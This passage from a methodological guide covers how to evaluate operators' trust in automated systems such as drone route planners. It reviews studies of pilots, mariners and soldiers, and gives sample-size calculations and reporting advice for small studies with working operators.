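| 12:04 | Sound route, live wind reading | Accepts after 9 seconds | 6 |
| 12:11 | Wind reading lost, bad route | Accepts after 6 seconds | 6 |
| 12:13 | Drone drifts toward a ridge | Takes manual control | 3 |
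| 12:20 | Wind reading restored, sound route | Rejects after 15 seconds | 4 |

The operator's trust fell only when the drone drifted toward the ridge, two minutes after the planner lost its wind reading. It stayed low after the reading returned, and the operator rejected a sound route. The evaluator should therefore ask whether the operator noticed the loss and return of the reading, and whether they knew that the planner depended on it. A trust rating at 12:20 would have shown only that the operator was unsure about the planner.

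## Running an evaluation with working operators

Much of the research on trust in automation uses students or members of online panels, who are cheap to recruit in large numbers. Gegoff and colleagues' participants, for instance, learned their task from a 20-minute video. People who fly medical supplies for a living may respond differently to a new display, but an evaluator can rarely recruit more than a few dozen of them.

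### Why results from students may not transfer

Training gives working operators knowledge that students can get only from the display. A display that explains why old wind readings lead to bad routes may help students a great deal but be no help to operators who learned this in their first week. Procedures also limit what operators can do. If an employer requires a manual check of every route near a power line, operators will make that check whatever the display shows.

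Students flying simulated drones risk losing a small bonus at most, whereas working operators may have to explain their decisions to an investigator after a real crash. This accountability could make operators check the planner more carefully, or make them follow it because a recommended route is easier to defend. Many operators have also used similar systems and will judge a new planner against them.

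The influences on operators' trust vary between professions. *Does the domain of technology impact user trust* (Pak and colleagues, 2017) describes Inagaki's argument that drivers and pilots may trust automation differently because their levels of training differ and drivers have less time to react. Inagaki concluded that each mode of transport needs its own research. Drone operators may differ from both groups. Niichel points out that in the United States they are subject to fewer guidelines than airline pilots.

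Working professionals may behave differently in a study than on the job. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (Tate, 2021) describes AI systems for reading medical images that helped physicians find cancers in controlled experiments, but in clinical practice costs rose and detection rates did not improve. Some researchers attribute this to a laboratory effect, in which people act differently because they know they are in an experiment. An evaluator can reduce the effect by using the operators' own controls, procedures and time limits.

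Students are still useful for a first trial because they can reveal software faults and confusing labels before the evaluator uses the time of operators who are hard to replace.

### Crewed flying experience and ratings of drones

Experience with other aircraft may affect how operators rate drones. In *Exploring the relationship between operator experience, propensity to trust automation and perceived system trustworthiness*, Grindley, Cherrett and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38 drone operators online using the PTT-A, which measures general propensity to trust automation, and the STS. The researchers compared operators who had at least 100 hours flying crewed aircraft with those who had less.

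The more experienced group rated drone systems significantly lower on the STS, but the two groups' PTT-A scores did not differ significantly. The lower ratings therefore seem to reflect beliefs about drones rather than a general distrust of machines. The evidence for this is limited, because a moderate difference in propensity to trust could easily fail to reach significance in a survey of 38 people. Even if the groups were equal in size, with 19 people each, the 95 percent interval on a difference would extend about 0.66 standard deviations either way.

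In a regression analysis, three facets of the PTT-A (competence, benevolence and integrity) significantly predicted perceived trustworthiness. An operator's STS score may therefore partly reflect their opinion of automation in general. But the operators completed both questionnaires in one survey, so a habit of giving high or low ratings could also have made the scores correlate.

The survey did not compare interfaces, so it cannot show which display would improve operators' trust. It also cannot show which group's trust was better calibrated. Operators with experience with crewed aircraft may know more about how aircraft fail, which could make their lower ratings more accurate. But they may also be comparing drones with airliners that have several backup systems, and so underrate drones that are good enough for their job.

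An evaluator could give both groups the same routes, some sound and some bad. If the experienced operators rejected more of the bad routes than the other group and accepted as many of the sound ones, their lower ratings would probably reflect useful knowledge. If they mainly rejected more of the sound routes, they would need evidence that the planner works.

### Mariners' responses to an AI assistant

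*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026) reports a survey of mariners that found no clear link between experience and trust. Professionals and students were recruited through the Antwerp Maritime Academy. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 completed it. About half of these were captains or officers of the watch, who are in charge of navigation during their shift.

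Participants saw chart and ship-tracking images of two potential collisions, one simple and one in dense traffic. They first described what they would do, then saw the decision of a simulated "maritime assistant" and scores for how much speed and rudder had influenced it. After each scenario, they completed 11 of the 12 Jian items on a five-point scale.

Trust did not differ measurably between the scenarios or between groups with different amounts of sea experience. Participants mostly disagreed with negative statements about the assistant but were neutral about positive ones. Few said they changed their decision after seeing its output (the median answer was 2 out of 5).

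The assistant always gave the correct decision, and most participants had already interpreted the situation correctly, so they had little reason to change their minds. The survey therefore cannot show whether they would have accepted good advice after making a mistake or rejected bad advice. The assistant's reliability also never changed, so their stable trust is not evidence of good calibration. Jirak and colleagues add that static images may have been too unrealistic, and suggest short videos instead.

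The scoring is also hard to interpret. Jirak and colleagues write that they reversed items 6 to 11 to make high scores mean more trust. But these are the positively worded items, so reversing them would make high scores mean less trust.

The participants' comments may be more useful to an evaluator than their scores. Participants worried about failed sensors, jammed or falsified GPS signals, and encounters in which one maneuver leads to another. They also feared that junior officers would stop learning to judge traffic for themselves. An evaluator could turn the first three concerns into test cases, for example by feeding the assistant a false position and recording whether officers notice. Studying the effect on junior officers' learning would take months or years.

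### Whether one faulty drone lowers trust in the others

When Jackson had people monitor two drones, an unreliable one lowered their trust in the reliable one. Researchers call this the pull-down effect. Lyons, Mator and colleagues (2024) looked for it among fighter pilots in *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?*. Dolan (2024) describes their study in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics of trust*.

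Thirteen active and retired fighter pilots flew six scenarios in a realistic cockpit simulator. In each, they watched four drones for errors, reported unusual behavior and chose one drone to strike a ground target. Four scenarios included an unreliable drone, and in the other two every drone worked perfectly. The researchers also gave some drones different names and apparent capabilities, in case this helped pilots judge them separately.

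The unreliable drone did not significantly lower pilots' trust in the reliable ones, and the drones' names and capabilities made no measurable difference. Pilots reported a higher workload for the unreliable drone than for the reliable ones. They may have spent effort working out which drone was at fault, which would help them keep their trust in each drone separate.

With 13 pilots, however, the study could have missed a moderate pull-down effect. Each pilot judged 24 drones, which makes their average more precise but does not show how much other pilots would differ. The study also does not establish that expertise protected the pilots, because the task differed from those in earlier experiments. A stronger test would compare novices and pilots in the same simulator. Lyons told Dolan that the result needs replication in other settings.

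### Questions that make sense to operators

Operators may object to questions that students would answer without complaint. For *Purpose, Performance, and Process Influence on Airline Pilot Trust in Automation Technology* (2024), Meyer offered the STS to about 3,000 airline pilots and found that they generally trusted automation. Meyer also asked for volunteers on a pilots' forum, in a discussion titled *Airline Pilot Trust in Automation Technology* (2024). One pilot there wrote of the designers' intent, "We just operate the damn thing," and called several of the questions invalid because flight automation does not reason or make decisions.

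A pilot who finds a question about the system's reasoning meaningless may answer with a low rating, which an evaluator could mistake for doubt about the system's methods. One pilot on a forum objected to such a question and complained that the survey did not specify which automation it meant. Another member disagreed with the objection, arguing that a flight computer does make decisions once the pilot has entered the settings. Naming a particular component would help, and the word "decision" may suit a route planner better than an autopilot that holds a set height.

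Before the main study, the evaluator can ask three or four operators to explain what each item means to them. If an item doesn't suit the job, the evaluator has to choose between keeping a familiar questionnaire and making it more relevant. Meyer kept the STS unchanged because the doctoral program required a validated questionnaire. Balfe and colleagues slightly reworded existing items for rail signalers and added the statement "I trust ARS".

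In *A generalizable method and case application for development and use*, Hicks (2023) developed a questionnaire for US Army aviation tests, the Aviation Systems – Trust Survey. Army pilots compared possible influences on trust, two at a time, to identify the most relevant ones. Hicks then tested a draft with pilots in various scenarios, refined it using exploratory factor analysis, and interviewed Army test experts. Unlike the STS, the final version comes with recommended remedies for particular trust problems, but its scores are not comparable with STS scores.

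Operators may also worry about who will see their answers. *Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation* warns that the way researchers present a survey can bias the answers of workers, pilots and drivers. An operator might hide distrust of a planner that management has just bought. The evaluator should tell operators who will see their individual scores, and use code numbers instead of names to link each person's sessions.

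### Planning with few operators

Recruitment is often slow. Meyer appealed for responses on a forum, offering a draw for five $100 gift cards, and reported 12 responses after a week and 50 after three weeks. An experiment takes more of an operator's time than a ten-minute survey, so evaluators should work out beforehand what they can learn from a small sample.

If each operator uses both interfaces, the 95 percent interval on the average difference extends either way by

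t × s × √[2(1 − r) / n]

Here s is the standard deviation of scores with each interface, r is the correlation between each operator's two scores, n is the number of operators, and t is a multiplier from standard tables, which is 2.13 for 16 operators. With s = 0.7 and r = 0.6, the result is 2.13 × 0.7 × √(0.8 / 16), or about 0.33 points.

If separate groups use the two interfaces, the interval extends by

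t × s × √(2 / n)

where n is now the number of operators per interface. With 8 in each group, this is 2.14 × 0.7 × √(2 / 8), or about 0.75 points.

| Design | Total operators | 95% interval extends by |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses both interfaces, r = 0.6 | 16 | ±0.33 |
| Everyone uses both interfaces, r = 0.3 | 16 | ±0.44 |
| Everyone uses both interfaces, r = 0.6 | 8 | ±0.52 |
| Separate groups | 16 | ±0.75 |
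| Separate groups | 70 | ±0.33 |

Suppose average trust is 0.4 points higher with the new display. If all 16 operators used both displays, the interval would run from 0.07 to 0.73, so trust probably rose. If a separate group of 8 used each display, it would run from −0.35 to 1.15, so trust could have fallen, stayed the same or risen a lot.

The standard deviation of 0.7 is plausible for a five-point scale. In *Feasibility of a multimodal AI-based clinical assessment platform in emergency care*, the standard deviations were 0.41 for performance, 0.74 for purpose and 0.81 for process. Standard deviations would probably be larger on a seven-point scale. With a standard deviation of 1, the two intervals for 16 operators would be about ±0.48 and ±1.07.

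Having everyone use both displays makes a small study feasible, but operators may carry knowledge from one display to the other. Besides varying the order, the evaluator can limit this by using different but equally difficult routes in the two sessions. If the first display still affects how operators respond to the second, the evaluator may have to rely on the first session alone, which again leaves 8 people per display.

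An evaluator needs even more data to test whether a display makes trust follow the planner's reliability more closely, because the test compares two differences. If 16 operators use both displays with both a good planner and a poor one, and all four scores correlate at 0.6, the interval is about ±0.47. With four different operators in each combination, it is about ±1.5, too wide to be useful on a five-point scale.

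If 16 operators each judge 12 bad routes, the evaluator has 192 decisions, but decisions by the same operator tend to be similar. If they correlate at 0.2, the 192 decisions provide only as much information as 192 / (1 + 11 × 0.2) = 60 independent ones. Doubling the number of routes per operator would raise this to about 69, while doubling the number of operators would raise it to 120. The evaluator should therefore calculate a correct rejection rate for each operator and analyze those rates, instead of treating all the decisions as independent.

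Finding no significant difference in a small study does not show that two displays are equivalent. Ternus (2024) divided 18 pilots between two versions of a flight advisory system in an Airbus A320 simulator and found no significant difference in perceived trustworthiness. If nine pilots had used each version and ratings had a standard deviation of 0.7, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would have been about ±0.7, so the study could have missed a large difference.

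To argue that two displays are practically equivalent, the evaluator should decide beforehand the largest difference that would not matter, such as half a point. If 16 operators use both displays, an observed difference of 0.1 gives an interval from −0.23 to 0.43, which lies within half a point of zero. With 8 operators per display, the interval is too wide to fit within that limit, whatever the observed difference.

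### How defense testers measure trust

Military testers often face these problems, because few people are qualified to operate a new weapon or aircraft. The testers also need evidence for several audiences, including the operators and the commanders who authorize a system's use.

Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that advises the US government, developed TOAST because testers previously had to infer trust from how much people relied on a system. *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* (Porter and Fealing, 2022) recommends it for any person using any system, and also for predicting when operators will misuse or disuse the system. This goes further than the evidence supports, because a trust score doesn't show when the system is wrong. TOAST is better suited to quick use after a trial, when a low score for understanding could prompt testers to examine the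 training or the display.

A questionnaire that scores well in the laboratory may not work in the field. In *Trust in automation measures for aeromedical settings*, Ranes, Wilkins and colleagues (2024) identified several high-quality measures that appear suitable for aeromedical work, but called for testing them in operational environments.

The US Department of Defense started the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) in 2023 to develop methods for assuring that AI systems are trustworthy, with an emphasis on how people interact with them. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* describes part of this work, in which Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues collected measures of trust from more than 80 soldiers who took part in table-top exercises, mock combat, simulations and engineering events. They also developed a trust survey specifically for AI weapon systems.

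The researchers also accompanied soldiers on a live exercise and recorded possible problems with how the soldiers used the equipment. They then built a virtual experiment with the same terrain, controllers and systems. A drone evaluator could similarly observe normal flights and recreate any confusing moments in a simulator, where it is safe to repeat them with different displays.

Mellinger, Brooks and colleagues published CaTE's guidebook in April 2025. It gives recommendations for developing and testing lethal autonomous weapons systems that use machine learning, and emphasizes both the system's trustworthiness and the operator's trust (*CaTE guidebook publication details and scope*, 2026). Evaluators of other systems can also distinguish trustworthiness from trust, but a cargo drone may need different test cases and standards of evidence from a weapon.

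Tate, writing for IDA, argues that trust means different things for operators, commanders and the public. An operator needs to rely on a system at the right times, which depends partly on training and familiarity. A commander needs enough justified confidence to authorize its use. Members of the public may want to know that it stays within ethical limits. A high average trust score from operators is therefore not enough for a commander to decide whether to deploy the system.

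Tate also argues that developers cannot build trust into a system through design and testing alone. Trust changes as people gain experience, and each audience needs its own evidence. Design still matters. Carter and colleagues showed that a voice that signaled errors helped people reject wrong advice. Tate accepts that developers must plan for human use from the start, because later changes to training or the interface cannot fix every problem.

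Tate recommends replacing general claims about trust with an assurance case, a set of explicit arguments that a system is trustworthy enough for a particular use. Tate defines a trustworthy system as one that does its job well, avoids doing harm, and works with its intended users in a way that leads them to use it correctly. For the route planner, one claim might be that operators reject at least 80 percent of bad routes caused by old wind readings. A test with working operators could support or refute that claim, but an average trust score could not.

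### What to report

Readers need enough detail to interpret a small study and combine it with others. The table gives entries from an imaginary test in which 16 operators each judged 40 routes with every combination of two displays and two planners. One planner was right 90 percent of the time and the other 65 percent.

| What to report | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Exact items and scoring | Full STS, with "the route planner" in place of "the system"; five-point scale; a separate average for each subscale |
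| Timing | PTT-A before the briefing; STS within two minutes of the last route in each combination; half the operators began with each display |
| System reliability shown | 36 of 40 routes sound with the better planner and 26 of 40 with the worse one; feedback after every route |
| Decisions by type of advice | Old display, worse planner: operators accepted 361 of 416 sound routes and rejected 94 of 224 bad ones; same counts for the other three combinations |
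| Understanding tests | Operators noticed a lost wind reading at 31 of 64 pauses with the old display and 55 of 64 with the new one; false reports of a loss for each display |
| Exclusions | 18 operators started; two missed the second session because of urgent flights, and the analysis omits them |
| Differences and intervals | The gap in STS performance scores between the planners was 0.60 points larger with the new display (95% interval 0.13 to 1.07) |

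The evaluator should describe the operators' training, relevant experience and working procedures, so that readers can judge whether the results apply to their own staff. Publishing each operator's scores lets other researchers reanalyze the data, but colleagues may identify someone from their age and flight hours. Reporting broad categories, such as more or less than 100 hours of crewed flight, reduces that risk.
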